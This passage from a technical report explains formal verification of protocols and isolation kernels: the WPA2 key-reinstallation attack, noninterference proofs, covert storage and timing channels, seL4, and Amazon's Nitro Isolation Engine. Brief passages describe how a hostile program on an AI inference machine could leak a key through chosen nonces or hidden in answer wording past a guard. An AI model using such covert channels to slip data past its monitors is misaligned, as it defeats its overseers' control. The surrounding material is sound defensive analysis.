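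He argues that the attack hardly matters, because a client that receives its own data back will almost certainly treat the connection as corrupt. He adds that the proofs had focused on much more damaging attacks and ruled some of them out even where TLS 1.3 ran alongside version 1.2. This is persuasive for web browsers but less so for machines that play equal roles. Suppose two key servers share a key, and each regularly connects to the other to check that it is still running. An attacker could make one of them answer its own query with "yes" for weeks after the other had failed. Drucker and Gueron prefer a remedy much like Lowe's, in which each pair of machines mixes both identities into the session. For TLS, they suggest using shared keys only together with a server certificate, or giving each key to only one client and one server.

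### WPA2 and the key that clients installed twice

Most Wi-Fi networks have used the WPA2 protocol to encrypt traffic. A client, such as a laptop, and the router start with a shared secret, usually derived from the network password. They then carry out a four-message handshake.

1. The router sends a nonce.
2. The client makes its own nonce, computes a session key from the shared secret and the two nonces, and sends its nonce to the router.
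3. The router computes the same session key and sends the client an encrypted group key, which all clients use for broadcasts.
4. The client installs both keys and confirms.

Installing a key means starting to encrypt with it. The sender encrypts each packet using the session key and a packet number that starts at zero and goes up by one each time. This number serves as a nonce, which means the encryption is safe only if no number is used twice with the same key.

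In 2005, He, Sundararajan, Datta, Derek and Mitchell formally analyzed the WPA2 handshake used in Wi-Fi and concluded that it was secure. For more than a decade, nobody found a serious attack apart from guessing the password. Then Vanhoef and Piessens, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), broke the protocol without learning the password or the session key. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a blog post about the attack, remarks that definitions matter greatly in formal analysis.

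The attack exploits how WPA2 handles lost messages. If the fourth handshake message doesn't arrive, the router resends the third, and the client responds by reinstalling the same key and resetting its packet number to zero. An attacker between the two only has to block the fourth message. The client encrypts some packets, receives the repeated third message, and then encrypts new packets with numbers it has already used. Reusing those numbers with the same key lets the attacker decrypt and replay traffic. With one of WPA2's three encryption methods, the attacker can also forge packets in both directions.

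Vanhoef and Piessens noted that the attack violates none of the properties proved for the handshake. The session key stays private and both sides have the right identity. According to Vanhoef's conference slides, the encryption method had a security proof too. But such proofs hold only while no packet number repeats, and nobody had proved that the handshake met this condition.

The 2005 theorem was true of a simpler protocol than the one devices run. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) identifies three simplifications in the 2005 model, each of which would have hidden the attack by itself. The model had no explicit properties for packet encryption. It left out every counter except the group key's, and assumed that this one only ever increased, which isn't true of devices that follow the standard. It also described each handshake as a fixed sequence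 of steps, without the loop that takes a client back to receive the third message again.

Repairs made to WPA2 without a proof turned out to be flawed. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures in 2017, and the IEEE, which publishes the standard, adopted slightly different ones. In *Release the Kraken*, Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) bypassed both sets of countermeasures. One method combined ordinary key messages with those a client exchanges when it wakes from power-saving mode. They concluded that formal modeling would help.

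Cremers and colleagues used Tamarin to model the four-message handshake, the separate handshake for new group keys, the power-saving mode and the queue in which messages wait for encryption. They also dropped the assumption of perfect encryption where it had failed. In their model, the attacker learns the whole key as soon as two different messages use the same key and packet number. The attacker gains more from this reuse than in reality, so a proof against this attacker also covers a weaker one.

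Without countermeasures, the model reproduces the key-reinstallation attacks. Cremers and colleagues added two of Vanhoef and Piessens's simple countermeasures: a client must not reset the packet number of a key already in use, and it must delete the group key before going to sleep. They then proved that all the keys stay secret unless the attacker obtains the shared secrets they depend on, and that the four-message handshake achieves injective agreement. The proof needed about 70 lemmas and two hours on an eight-core computer, which is modest for a standard of more than 3,000 pages. The hardest part was showing that packet numbers never repeat, a property the 2005 analysis had left out.

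They found no way to make a patched client reinstall an old group key, but they didn't prove that it was impossible. Reinstalling an old key could let an attacker replay broadcasts.

### From a proved protocol to running code

A flaw in a protocol affects even programs that implement it correctly. The key reinstallation flaw was in the Wi-Fi standard itself, so devices that followed the standard were vulnerable. Within the limits of the model, a proof of the protocol rules out such flaws for every program that follows the specification.

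Proving a specification secure doesn't show that a program follows it. Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2017) state in their slides, *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*, that they analyze only the specification. Two Wi-Fi flaws are examples of what such an analysis leaves out. The client software in Android 6.0 cleared the session key from memory after installing it, apparently because of a suggestion in the standard. When the third handshake message arrived again, the software installed an all-zero key, which any attacker can guess. Vanhoef and Piessens estimated that 31.2% of Android devices were vulnerable. In a later flaw, Kr00k, some Wi-Fi chips kept encrypting and sending data after a client had disconnected. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger point out that Kr00k doesn't contradict their proof, because the standard doesn't allow what those chips did.

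Ruling out such errors requires a refinement proof, which shows that the model allows everything the program can do. Project Everest, a large effort at Microsoft Research, set out to build a complete verified program for secure web connections, including its cryptographic code. Without similar work, a proof about SPDM, the protocol a server uses to check the identity of its accelerators, wouldn't cover the firmware on any particular chip.

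The Dolev–Yao model assumes that the attacker controls the network and that the two communicating machines follow the protocol. The second assumption may fail when a handshake crosses a boundary like the gateway's, because the inference machine itself may be running hostile software. Such software can choose its nonce instead of drawing it at random, and a 256-bit nonce has room for a complete encryption key. TLS and WPA2 both send their nonces unencrypted, so an accomplice on the network could read the key from the handshake. Secrecy and agreement don't rule this out, because they concern only the session key and the identities of the two ends. Encrypting the answers would make matters worse, since the outgoing filter can't inspect encrypted text. The gateway's designers would have to let a small trusted component conduct the handshake and draw the nonces, and keep the inference machine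 from influencing either.

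## How can one state and prove that no information leaks?

The secrecy proved for TLS and WPA2 doesn't stop a hostile program on High from signaling to Low through its choice of nonces or the timing of its replies. Ruling out such signaling requires noninterference, the property that one domain's actions don't affect what another can observe. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) introduced it in *Security Policies and Security Models*.

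Earlier definitions of security mostly described a mechanism. In the Bell–La Padula model, probably the most influential, a program may read only data at or below its own level and write only data at or above it. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) explains how a system can follow these rules and still leak. Two of the operations Bell and La Padula published for Multics, an early time-sharing system, let information flow from a higher level to a lower one. The model restricted access to files but didn't count the system's own access tables as data. A definition based on what Low can observe covers those tables too, because it applies wherever in the machine High leaves a trace.

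### Deleting High's actions

Rushby's version of the definition treats a computer as a machine that changes state when a domain performs an action. It uses the following symbols.

- *s*₀ is the initial state.
- *a* is an action, such as a command, and dom(*a*) is the domain that performs it.
- step(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows when action *a* happens in state *s*.
- output(*s*, *a*) is the reply that dom(*a*) receives.
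- *α* is a sequence of actions of any length, and do(*α*) is the state that the machine reaches from *s*₀ after all of them.
- *u* ⇝ *v* means that the policy lets domain *u* influence domain *v*. Suppose that Low ⇝ High holds and High ⇝ Low doesn't.
- purge(*α*, *v*) is what remains of *α* after deleting the actions of every domain that may not influence *v*.

The machine is secure if this equation holds for every *α* and every *a*:

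output(do(*α*), *a*) = output(do(purge(*α*, dom(*a*))), *a*)

Suppose Low performs *a*. The left side is the reply Low gets after everything in *α* has happened, and the right side is the reply Low would have got if High had done nothing. Rushby describes *a* as an experiment by which Low tries to learn something about *α*. If the two replies agree for every sequence *α* and every experiment *a*, Low can't find out what High did, or even whether High did anything.

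The absence of leaks is harder to test than the correctness of a guard. A single illegal message is enough to show that a guard is faulty, but detecting interference requires comparing two runs, because every reply in a single run may look ordinary. There are infinitely many pairs of runs to compare.

### Checking single steps

Goguen and Meseguer get around this with "unwinding conditions", which concern one action at a time. Whoever writes the proof first decides which states look the same to each domain *u*. The notation *s* ≈ᵤ *t* means that *s* and *t* look the same to *u*. Three conditions must then hold for all states and actions.

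1. Output consistency: if *s* ≈ᵤ *t* and *u* performs *a*, then output(*s*, *a*) = output(*t*, *a*). States that look the same to a domain give it the same replies.
2. Step consistency: if *s* ≈ᵤ *t*, then step(*s*, *a*) ≈ᵤ step(*t*, *a*). No action turns a hidden difference into a visible one.
3. Local respect: if dom(*a*) may not influence *u*, then *s* ≈ᵤ step(*s*, *a*). High's actions change nothing that Low can see.

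Comparing two copies of the machine shows why these conditions are enough. One copy carries out the whole of *α*, and the other skips High's actions. Both start in *s*₀, so they look the same to Low. When Low's turn comes, both copies perform the action, and by step consistency they still look the same. When High's turn comes, only one copy acts. By local respect, that copy looks to Low as it did before, so it still looks like the other one. The two copies therefore look the same to Low after any number of actions, and output consistency guarantees that Low's next experiment gets the same reply from both.

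A proof about infinitely many runs thus becomes a finite list of checks, one set for each kind of action. Rushby also proved a converse, that every machine satisfying the equation has some choice of views that meets all three conditions. In his construction, two states count as the same for *u* if no further sequence of actions could lead to different replies for *u*. So when a proof attempt fails, either its author chose the wrong views or the machine leaks.

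### A queue with one slot

Suppose Low sends messages up through a queue and High reads them. The queue holds one message at a time and starts empty.

| Action | If the slot is empty | If the slot is full |
|---|---|---|
| Low sends *m* | The queue stores *m* and replies OK | The queue keeps the old message and replies FULL |
| High reads | High gets the reply NONE | High gets the message, and the slot becomes empty |

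All the messages travel upward, as the policy requires. Let *α* be "Low sends *m*₁, High reads", and let *a* be "Low sends *m*₂". In the full run, High has emptied the slot, so Low gets OK. In the purged run, *m*₁ is still there, so Low gets FULL. The two sides of the equation therefore differ, and Low can tell from the reply whether High has read *m*₁.

Two cooperating programs can turn this into a steady channel. The program on Low tries to send a message at every clock tick. Between ticks, the program on High reads to signal a 1 and does nothing to signal a 0. Low's next attempt returns OK for a 1 and FULL for a 0. Every attempt leaves the slot full, so the channel is ready for the next bit, and a 256-bit key takes 256 ticks after the first.

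No choice of views satisfies both unwinding conditions, output consistency and local respect. Low gets different replies from a full and an empty slot, so output consistency requires these states to look different to Low. But High's read changes one into the other, which then violates local respect. If full and empty were defined to look the same to Low, local respect would hold but output consistency would fail.

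The repaired queue always replies SENT to Low, and silently discards the new message if the slot is full. For the proof, we treat all states of the queue as looking the same to Low. Output consistency holds because there is only one possible reply. Step consistency and local respect hold because no action can lead to a state that looks different. (For High, we can treat only identical states as looking the same, and the conditions still hold because Low may influence High.) By the unwinding theorem, the repaired queue doesn't leak.

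Messages can be lost because Low gets no acknowledgments. If Low sends *m*₁ and *m*₂ before High reads, *m*₂ disappears and neither side knows. Low can send everything three times, but it never finds out whether a copy arrived. *Experimental Results of Covert Channel Limitation in One Way Communication Systems*, a set of conference slides, describes the same tradeoff for whole networks, where a one-way fiber is unreliable but a filter that lets only acknowledgments back down creates a covert channel. An operator can make losses rare by limiting Low to a rate that High can always keep up with. If a hostile High then stops reading, it loses only messages meant for it.

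### The same leak in aircraft software

ARINC 653 is an avionics standard for separation kernels, which let several programs share one computer. Its queues must not lose messages, so a program that sends to a full queue gets an error. Zhao, Sanán and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning About Information Flow Security of Separation Kernels with Channel-based Communication*, modeled the standard's communication services and tried to prove a form of noninterference. The proof failed at local respect because a receiver can cause the sender to get this error by not reading its messages. The receiver's buffer fills up, the kernel can't deliver anything more, and the sender's buffer then fills up too.

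They considered three remedies from earlier work by McCullough. An unlimited buffer would never be full, but a sender could use up all the memory. A kernel could also make the sender wait for a free slot, but their model didn't allow communication to block a program. The third remedy was to let messages be lost, and they completed the proof after allowing both buffers to drop messages. The proof covers 15 kinds of events and took about 7,000 lines and eight person-months. The team then read the source code of two open-source kernels, XtratuM and POK, and found the leak in both.

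Zhao, Sanán and colleagues (2017), in *Refinement-based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels*, extended the work to VxWorks 653, a commercial kernel, and found the queue leak there too. They also describe a leak that violates step consistency. When a program opens a port, which is its end of a communication channel, the kernel numbers the port from a shared counter. The program cannot see the counter until its own request reveals the value. If it gets number 5 and then number 7, it knows that another program opened a port in between. Assigning all port numbers in advance closes this leak without losing any messages.

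Zhao and colleagues consider the queue leak a high risk and the counter a slow channel. The queue is also harder to fix, because the safety standard forbids the change that would close the leak. A queue with limited memory and no feedback to the sender cannot guarantee delivery to a reader that may stop reading.

Code can also violate noninterference even when its specification satisfies it. Suppose the queue's specification allows a reply of either OK or FULL at any time, and a programmer returns FULL exactly when the slot is full. The program passes an ordinary refinement proof because the specification allows everything it does, but its replies leak whether the slot is full. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues therefore use a form of noninterference that rejects any specification that leaves open a choice whose outcome programs can see.

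### When High may reach Low through a guard

At the gatehouse, High has to influence Low for visitors to get answers, but it may do so only through the guard. In symbols, High ⇝ Guard and Guard ⇝ Low hold, but High ⇝ Low doesn't. Such a policy is intransitive, because permission for the two steps doesn't imply permission for the direct step.

The original equation is too strict for this policy. purge(*α*, Low) deletes everything High did, including the lookup that produced ADMIT, so any guard that forwards an answer violates the equation. Adding High ⇝ Low to the policy would remove the conflict, but it would also allow a direct cable from High to Low that bypasses the guard.

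Haigh and Young found the definition that Rushby adopts. It replaces purge with ipurge, which keeps an action by High if the guard acts later in the sequence and could have carried its effects to Low. Take this sequence:

1. High writes an answer for visitor 1.
2. The guard forwards what it has received.
3. High writes an answer for visitor 2.

ipurge(*α*, Low) deletes only the third action. Low may see the effects of the first, but must not notice anything about the third until the guard acts again. The equation is otherwise unchanged:

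output(do(*α*), *a*) = output(do(ipurge(*α*, dom(*a*))), *a*)

The only unwinding condition that changes is step consistency, which now applies only to states that look the same to both *u* and the domain that acts. When the guard acts, what Low sees next may therefore depend only on what Low saw before and what the guard could see.

Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt to cover such policies was incorrect, as they recognized in a second paper. Rushby argued that Haigh and Young's unwinding theorem was probably either false or applicable to very few systems, and he verified his own theorem with a proof checker. In 2012, van der Meyden's *Architectural Refinement and Notions of Intransitive Noninterference* still compared a range of definitions. Anyone who claims to have proved noninterference for a system with a guard should state which definition they used.

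The intransitive form puts no limit on what the guard releases. Suppose High sends the guard the entire personnel file and the guard copies it to Low. The guard acted after High, so ipurge deletes nothing, both sides of the equation are identical, and the system counts as secure. The proof covers only which components may pass information to which, so the guard still needs its own specification. Rushby notes in a footnote that specifying what the components in the middle must do is "a separate problem". In the AI gateway, the intransitive property could hold while a hostile program hides data in the wording of every answer.

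### Leaks through time

In a storage channel, High changes something the machine stores, and Low reads it or gets a reply that depends on it. The FULL reply and the port counter are storage channels. In a timing channel, Low learns something from when an event happens or how long it takes.

The equation compares replies but not the time they take, so the repaired queue may still leak. Suppose the kernel needs 200 nanoseconds to copy a message into an empty slot, but only 50 to discard one. Low always gets the reply SENT, but with a good enough clock it can tell whether the slot was full, so High can signal exactly as before. The proof is still correct, because in the model step(*s*, *a*) takes no time and the reply is SENT in both runs.

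The model can catch this leak only if its output includes the duration. The full run then gives (SENT, 200) and the purged run (SENT, 50), so the equation fails. A programmer could repair the queue again by copying every message and discarding the unwanted copies. On a real processor, however, the duration of a copy also depends on caches and other shared hardware, which the model would have to describe too. Murray and colleagues' proof for the seL4 kernel covers storage channels but gives little assurance about timing channels, because its model has no explicit time.

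Making the sender wait for a free slot has the same problem. The developer's blog flak shows this with a pipe, a one-way connection between two programs. The writer keeps filling the pipe with junk. The reader waits as many seconds as the digit it is sending, then empties the pipe. The writer measures how long it was stuck and prints the digit, even though no data has traveled backward through the pipe.

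A model without a clock can still expose some timing channels if it includes the order of events. Zhao and colleagues (2017) included the kernel's schedule in their model. A scheduler that skips idle programs violates step consistency, because a program can signal to others by choosing whether to be idle, which changes when they get their turns. ARINC 653 avoids this with a fixed schedule that leaves an idle program's turn unused.

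### Measuring what remains

Noninterference either holds or fails, so a leak of one bit a year violates it just as a broken guard does. When designers can't close a channel, they also need to know how fast it can leak information. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), written for the US Defense Department's evaluation program, calls for developers to identify the covert channels, determine the highest rate each could reach, and deal with them under a defined policy.

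If every signal arrives correctly, the leak rate is the number of bits per signal divided by the time per signal. The queue with the FULL reply carries one bit per attempt, so at 1,000 attempts a second it leaks 1,000 bits per second. The pipe sends digits from 1 to 9. If all nine are equally likely, each digit carries log₂ 9, or about 3.2, bits and takes five seconds on average, so the pipe leaks about 0.6 bits per second. A 256-bit key would still leak through the pipe in about seven minutes.

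Noise lowers the rate. If Low misreads each one-bit signal with probability *p*, and High sends *r* signals per second, information theory gives the highest rate at which data can get through reliably:

*C* = *r* × (1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*))

With *p* = 0.11, this is almost exactly half of *r*. The queue would then leak 500 bits per second, because the two programs can correct the errors by sending extra bits. The rate falls to zero only at *p* = 0.5, when the bits Low receives are no more informative than coin tosses.

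The Network Pump, developed at the US Naval Research Laboratory, is a compromise between losing messages and leaking freely. It sends Low acknowledgments, but places a buffer between the two sides and adds noise to the timing (Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues, 2012). Low can then send messages reliably, while High can still leak information to Low, but more slowly, at a rate the designers have to calculate.

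A demonstration like the one with the pipe gives only a lower limit on the leak rate, since a better-designed pair of programs could signal in milliseconds instead of seconds. The formula gives an upper limit, but only for the channel it describes, so it leaves out any channels that nobody has found.

It's also hard to say what rate is acceptable. The Defense Department's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, from the 1980s, classed rates above 100 bits per second as high because many terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It usually accepted rates below 1 bit per second, but even at 1 bit per second, a 256-bit key would leak in a little over four minutes.

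## How were isolation kernels and hypervisors verified, and what do their proofs leave out?

Noninterference is a statement about an abstract machine that performs actions and returns outputs. A real kernel is thousands of lines of C compiled to machine code, so a proof about the abstract machine is of little use until someone connects it to the code that runs. Murray and colleagues did this in 2013 for seL4, a general-purpose microkernel. A microkernel contains only the mechanisms that need full control of the processor, while device drivers, file systems and network software run outside it as ordinary programs. Amazon has since used similar methods on part of a hypervisor, the software that lets many customers' virtual machines share one server.

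### Refinement

A refinement proof connects a concrete system to a more abstract description by showing that the system can do only what the description allows. Suppose a kernel's specification requires the kernel to give a free block to any program that requests memory, but doesn't specify which block. If the C code always picks the free block with the lowest address, it refines the specification, because that block is free.

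Murray and colleagues define this for two machines, a concrete one *C* and an abstract one *A*. *C* refines *A* if, for every starting state *s* and every sequence of actions *α*,

execution(*C*, *s*, *α*) ⊆ execution(*A*, *s*, *α*)

Here execution(*C*, *s*, *α*) is the set of states that *C* can reach from *s* by performing *α*. If blocks 3, 5 and 8 are free, the specification allows any of them to be allocated, and the code always allocates block 3. If a bug made the code allocate block 4, which another program was using, the outcome would be outside the set the specification allows and the proof would fail.

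Refinement proofs can also be chained. If the machine code refines the C code, and the C code refines the specification, then the machine code refines the specification. Researchers can therefore prove a security property about a short specification, and the property will also hold for the code if refinement preserves it. Refinement preserves the form of noninterference chosen for seL4, and Murray and colleagues estimate that working on the specification cut their effort roughly tenfold.

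### seL4, from specification to machine code

The chain for seL4 has four levels, which Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe in detail.

1. The abstract specification defines what each kernel call does.
2. The design specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The team first wrote this level as a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation, and a tool translated it into the language of the Isabelle proof checker. Developers could run test programs on the prototype while the design was still changing.
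3. The C code is a second, handwritten version, built for speed. Compiling the Haskell prototype would have brought in supporting software much larger than the kernel.
4. The binary is the machine code that the processor executes.

The proof finished in 2009 shows that the C code refines the abstract specification, a property called functional correctness. Much of the work went into proving invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every kernel call. For example, kernel code can safely follow a pointer without checking it only if no sequence of earlier calls could have left a bad pointer there, so the proof has to cover all the other calls as well.

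A later proof, largely automated with solvers that decide logical formulas without human guidance, connected the C code to the binary, so nobody has to trust the compiler or the linker, which assembles the compiled pieces. The result fits together logically with the earlier ones, though it isn't a single theorem inside Isabelle. By 2014 the kernel had on the order of 10,000 lines of code, and the specifications and proofs had 480,000.

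### Integrity and information flow

Functional correctness doesn't guarantee isolation. If the specification let every program read all memory, correct code would allow it too. The team therefore also proved security properties of the specification.

A program on seL4 can use an object, such as a block of memory, only if it holds a capability for that object. Each capability refers to one object and lists what its holder may do with that object. The kernel stores all capabilities, so programs can't forge them. The integrity proof, finished in 2011, shows that the running program's capabilities authorize every change to the system's state. A companion result, authority confinement, shows that in suitable configurations no program can gain authority. In such a configuration, network software for Low that starts without write access to the guard's memory will never get it.

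The 2013 information-flow proof covers confidentiality. Murray and colleagues assume that all programs are malicious, collude, and know the whole system's code and configuration. They also assume a single processor core, trustworthy hardware and a physically secure machine. They found no leak that required fixing existing kernel code, but they had to add a scheduler and forbid several features between partitions, seL4's equivalent of domains.

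- The new scheduler gives each partition a turn of fixed length in a fixed order, much as ARINC 653 does. The old one's priorities now apply only within a partition.
- Partitions receive no interrupts, the signals by which devices demand attention, because these would open a channel. Drivers have to keep checking their devices instead.
- Partitions can't exchange messages that make the sender wait for the receiver, since the waiting time carries information backward, as it did through the pipe.
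- No partition may hold a capability whose deletion another partition could notice. This was one of the less obvious leaks that the proof exposed.

Partitions can still communicate, but only through shared memory that is read-only for one side and notifications that never make the sender wait. This is enough for the gatehouse, where High writes its reply into a page that the guard can read, and the guard writes approved replies into another page that Low can read. An initial program sets up the partitions and these pages. Because it holds authority over everything, it must then destroy itself, and the theorem applies only after it has done so.

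A partition can still overrun its turn by making a kernel call just before the turn ends, because the kernel doesn't respond to the timer until it finishes the call or reaches a safe place to stop. Suppose two partitions take turns of 10 milliseconds and the second can tell whether its turn started late. The first can then send one bit every 20 milliseconds and leak a 256-bit key in about five seconds. Murray and colleagues describe a fix that refuses kernel calls near the end of a turn, but they leave it to whoever deploys the system because it reduces performance.

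### Which assumptions remain

The 2013 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the boot code were correct. The table tracks these assumptions and two restrictions on the machine.

| Assumption in 2013 | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| The compiler is correct | The binary proof removed it, in configurations that have this proof |
| Handwritten assembly code is correct | Still an assumption in 2014 |
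| The hardware behaves as modeled, and the kernel manages caches correctly | Still an assumption, which the developers test |
| The kernel's boot code is correct | Still unverified, although a separate proof covers the program that sets up partitions after boot |
| The machine uses one processor core | Multicore versions exist but are unverified |
| No device accesses memory directly | Murray and colleagues hoped that newer hardware would let them relax it |

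In 2014, verified versions of seL4 existed only for two generations of Arm processors, ARMv6 and ARMv7. The project now has proofs for Arm, RISC-V and Intel processors, but not every property has been proved for each of them. For example, the proofs still don't cover Intel's extensions for running virtual machines. A buyer therefore has to check the exact configuration against the project's list of verified configurations.

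The project has found small defects in every class of unverified kernel code, including boot code and assumptions about the compiler and hardware. It reports no functional-correctness defects in the verified code since 2009. This is the developers' own count, but it suggests that evaluators should concentrate on the assumptions. A small guard can run on a single core, but an inference machine's host computer usually needs many cores and often runs virtual machines. Amazon's proof concerns hardware of that kind.

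### How Amazon's hypervisor lost its privileges

A hypervisor keeps virtual machines apart mainly through address translation. When a program in virtual machine A uses a memory address, A's operating system translates it into an address that A treats as physical. On Arm processors, a second set of tables, the Stage Two tables, then translates that into a real physical address. A's page 7 might be page 5,012 of the server's memory, while B's page 7 is page 9,300. No ordinary instruction in A can reach B's data as long as A's Stage Two tables contain none of B's pages, so anyone who controls those tables can break the isolation.

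In Amazon's cloud, the Nitro Hypervisor used to control virtual machines. It also contained device drivers and business logic, and its designers hadn't planned for verification. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains how engineers moved the critical part into a new program, the Nitro Isolation Engine, which runs beneath the hypervisor. The hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create, how much memory they get and when they run. To do anything that touches a virtual machine's data, it now has to send the engine a request, known as a hypercall, and the engine checks each one.

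The engine applies Rushby's separation kernel to a cloud server. Suppose an attacker takes over the hypervisor and asks the engine to add page 9,300 to A's table. The engine should refuse, because the page belongs to B. If B has shut down, the engine may reassign the page, but only after erasing it. The attacker could still stop A from running, because the hypervisor controls scheduling. Amazon doesn't claim to have proved availability.

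According to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the engine controls access to virtual machines' memory, processor registers, and input and output devices. Amazon made it generally available in June 2026 on virtual machines that run on Graviton5, its own 192-core processor. Customers can't turn the engine off.

### What Amazon proved

Amazon's team wrote the engine in μRust, a subset of the Rust programming language that leaves out features that are hard to reason about. They defined the meaning of μRust in Isabelle and gave each operation a contract with a precondition, which must hold before the operation starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it ends. For example, a virtual processor that requests to be turned on must already be on, so the contract requires the engine to return the error code AlreadyOn and leave everything else unchanged. The second requirement matters for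 isolation because it rules out a function that returns the right code but also alters another customer's memory.

To prove that code meets its contract, the team works out the weakest precondition, the least that must be true beforehand for the code to work. For example, to add *x* + *y*, the sum must fit into the space reserved for it. The team then shows that the contract's precondition guarantees the weakest precondition. The proofs also show that each operation finishes, so the verified code can't crash or loop forever.

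The confidentiality proof uses a simpler description of the hypervisor, in which each hypercall happens in a single step. A refinement proof links this description to the contracts. The team then proved that the description satisfies a form of step consistency, with an exception for information that a virtual machine is allowed to release. As with the guard, the strength of the theorem depends on what this exception covers. The integrity theorem shows that operations on one virtual machine don't affect another's private state.

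Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, reported about 260,000 lines of models and proofs in December 2025. By mid-2026 there were about 330,000. Mulligan also reported separate proofs, in other tools, for the locks that stop two cores from changing the same data at once. One of these tools is Verus, which checks Rust code against a specification. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) describes Amazon's use of it. A complete argument must combine those results with the Isabelle proofs, because the single-step description is accurate only if the locks work.

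### What stays trusted

Mulligan's announcement claimed functional correctness for "all operations", but Chong, Dockins and colleagues give a narrower list in their 2026 conference abstract. The proofs cover the core hypercalls for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility calls, and part of the handling of aborts, which occur when a program touches memory it can't access. They don't yet cover some parts of the engine itself, including its management of PCI devices (such as network cards, drives and accelerators) and its virtual interrupt controller.

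Saidi names the Rust compiler and the hardware among the proof's assumptions. Because the compiler is assumed to be correct, the proof doesn't extend to the compiled binary, as seL4's does. It also relies on a specification of the Graviton5 architecture, according to NWQuantum's *Isabelle/HOL*, and the real processor has to match that specification. The server also has to start the right software. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* reports that the company has applied formal methods to the boot code of the Nitro Controller, a separate device that connects the server to the rest of the cloud.

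Outsiders can't yet check most of this, whereas seL4's code and proofs are open source. Amazon has published a white paper and AutoCorrode, its library for reasoning about μRust, but in June 2026 Saidi wrote only that Amazon planned to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs. NCC Group, a security company, independently reviewed the Nitro System in 2023, before Amazon announced the engine.

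### Was it the first?

Researchers worked on verifying hypervisors long before Nitro, which Saidi calls "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor". The bibliography of *Secure System Virtualization* (2020) lists a 2009 paper by Leinenbach and Santen on verifying Microsoft's Hyper-V.

SeKVM is a closer precedent. Researchers at Columbia University took KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, and split it into a small trusted core and a large remainder that can't reach virtual machines' data. In 2021 they published proofs that the core protects the confidentiality and integrity of that data. Their model included several processor cores, shared page tables and caches, which most earlier proofs had left out, so that the result would hold on the hardware that clouds use. Mulligan names SeKVM among the inspirations for Amazon's engine, and both designs take privileges away from a large hypervisor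 in much the same way.

Amazon Science makes the more careful claim that this is the first formally verified hypervisor deployed in a commercial cloud. That seems right if "verified" refers to the covered operations of one component, because SeKVM was a research system, whereas Amazon's engine runs by default under paying customers' workloads. Saidi's broader wording is hard to defend if a "cloud hypervisor" is one designed for cloud hardware.

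Arm's confidential computing architecture uses a similar division. The processor sets aside protected memory for virtual machines called realms. A small piece of firmware manages the realms, while the ordinary hypervisor allocates their memory but cannot read it. Researchers from Columbia and Arm published a verification of an early version of this firmware in 2022.

### Speculative execution and shared caches

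When a program reaches a check, a modern processor may predict the result and keep executing before the result is available. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the work. The Spectre attacks, disclosed in 2018, exploit the traces that this speculative execution leaves.

Suppose a kernel call takes an index *i*, checks that *i* lies within a list, reads entry *i*, and uses that entry to pick a row from a table. An attacker calls it with an *i* that points beyond the list, at a secret byte. The processor predicts that the check will succeed, reads the secret byte and fetches the matching row. When the check fails, the processor discards the results, but the row stays in the cache. The attacker learns the secret byte by measuring which row now loads fastest.

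The C code and the proof are correct. In the model, the read never happens if the check fails. Further work on the same model would not reveal the leak, because the model omits the discarded instructions and the time it takes to load a row.

Amazon avoids sharing the hardware that most of these attacks need. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* explains that most virtual machines get their own processor cores for as long as they run, so they don't share the two levels of cache closest to the core. Cheaper "burstable" machines may take turns on the same core, and the hypervisor clears what the previous one left behind. The hypervisor also keeps customers' memory out of its own address space, which protected it against the L1 Terminal Fault attack.

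Some machines still share the larger third-level cache, which customers can avoid by renting a large enough machine or a whole server. These sensible precautions matter more than the Isabelle proofs for someone worried about Spectre, but they are design decisions, and no proof shows that they work. Proofs about timing do exist for small programs. AWS used formal methods to show that secrets have a negligible effect on the processing time of s2n-tls, its own TLS program.

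The seL4 researchers have a more ambitious approach called time protection, which combines three measures intended to make the kernel isolate domains in time as it already does in memory.

1. The kernel divides the large caches among domains. The address of a memory page determines which part of the cache it can occupy, so the kernel can do this by choosing which pages each domain gets.
2. It resets the smaller caches and prediction tables inside the core whenever it switches domains.
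3. It makes every switch take the same time, because a reset takes longer if the previous domain left more data to write back.

Members of the group built a prototype on seL4 in 2019. In 2023 they published a machine-checked proof about a general model of an operating system with these measures. The proof doesn't cover seL4's code, and the project's current list of proved properties doesn't include freedom from timing channels. The kernel also can't reset hidden state unless the processor provides a way to do so, and many processors don't provide a way to reset all of it. In 2013, Murray and colleagues thought the most anyone could expect on ordinary hardware was to slow timing channels. That is probably still the safer assumption for the hardware in today's data centers.

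### Devices that read memory directly

Page tables restrict what programs can reach, but many devices access memory without going through them. A network card usually uses direct memory access (DMA) to copy incoming data into memory without involving the processor. The driver supplies the address. If a hostile driver for Low supplied an address in High's memory, the card could read the personnel files and send them out, even if the guard and the kernel executed every instruction correctly.

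Murray and colleagues therefore ruled out DMA, and called this the strongest restriction on their configurations. A text guard can work without DMA because the processor can copy short messages, but an inference machine needs it to load terabytes of weights into accelerators.

The usual remedy is an IOMMU, a hardware unit that translates and checks the addresses devices use. Help Net Security's *NOVA microhypervisor brings AMD DMA isolation to shared AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that NOVA, a small hypervisor from BlueRock, can now use the IOMMU on AMD processors to control which pages of memory each device may reach. Its developers also publish formal specifications and proofs, although the project remains experimental. When a system uses an IOMMU, a proof of isolation has to cover the code that fills in the IOMMU's tables as well as the page tables for programs.

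### The wrong configuration

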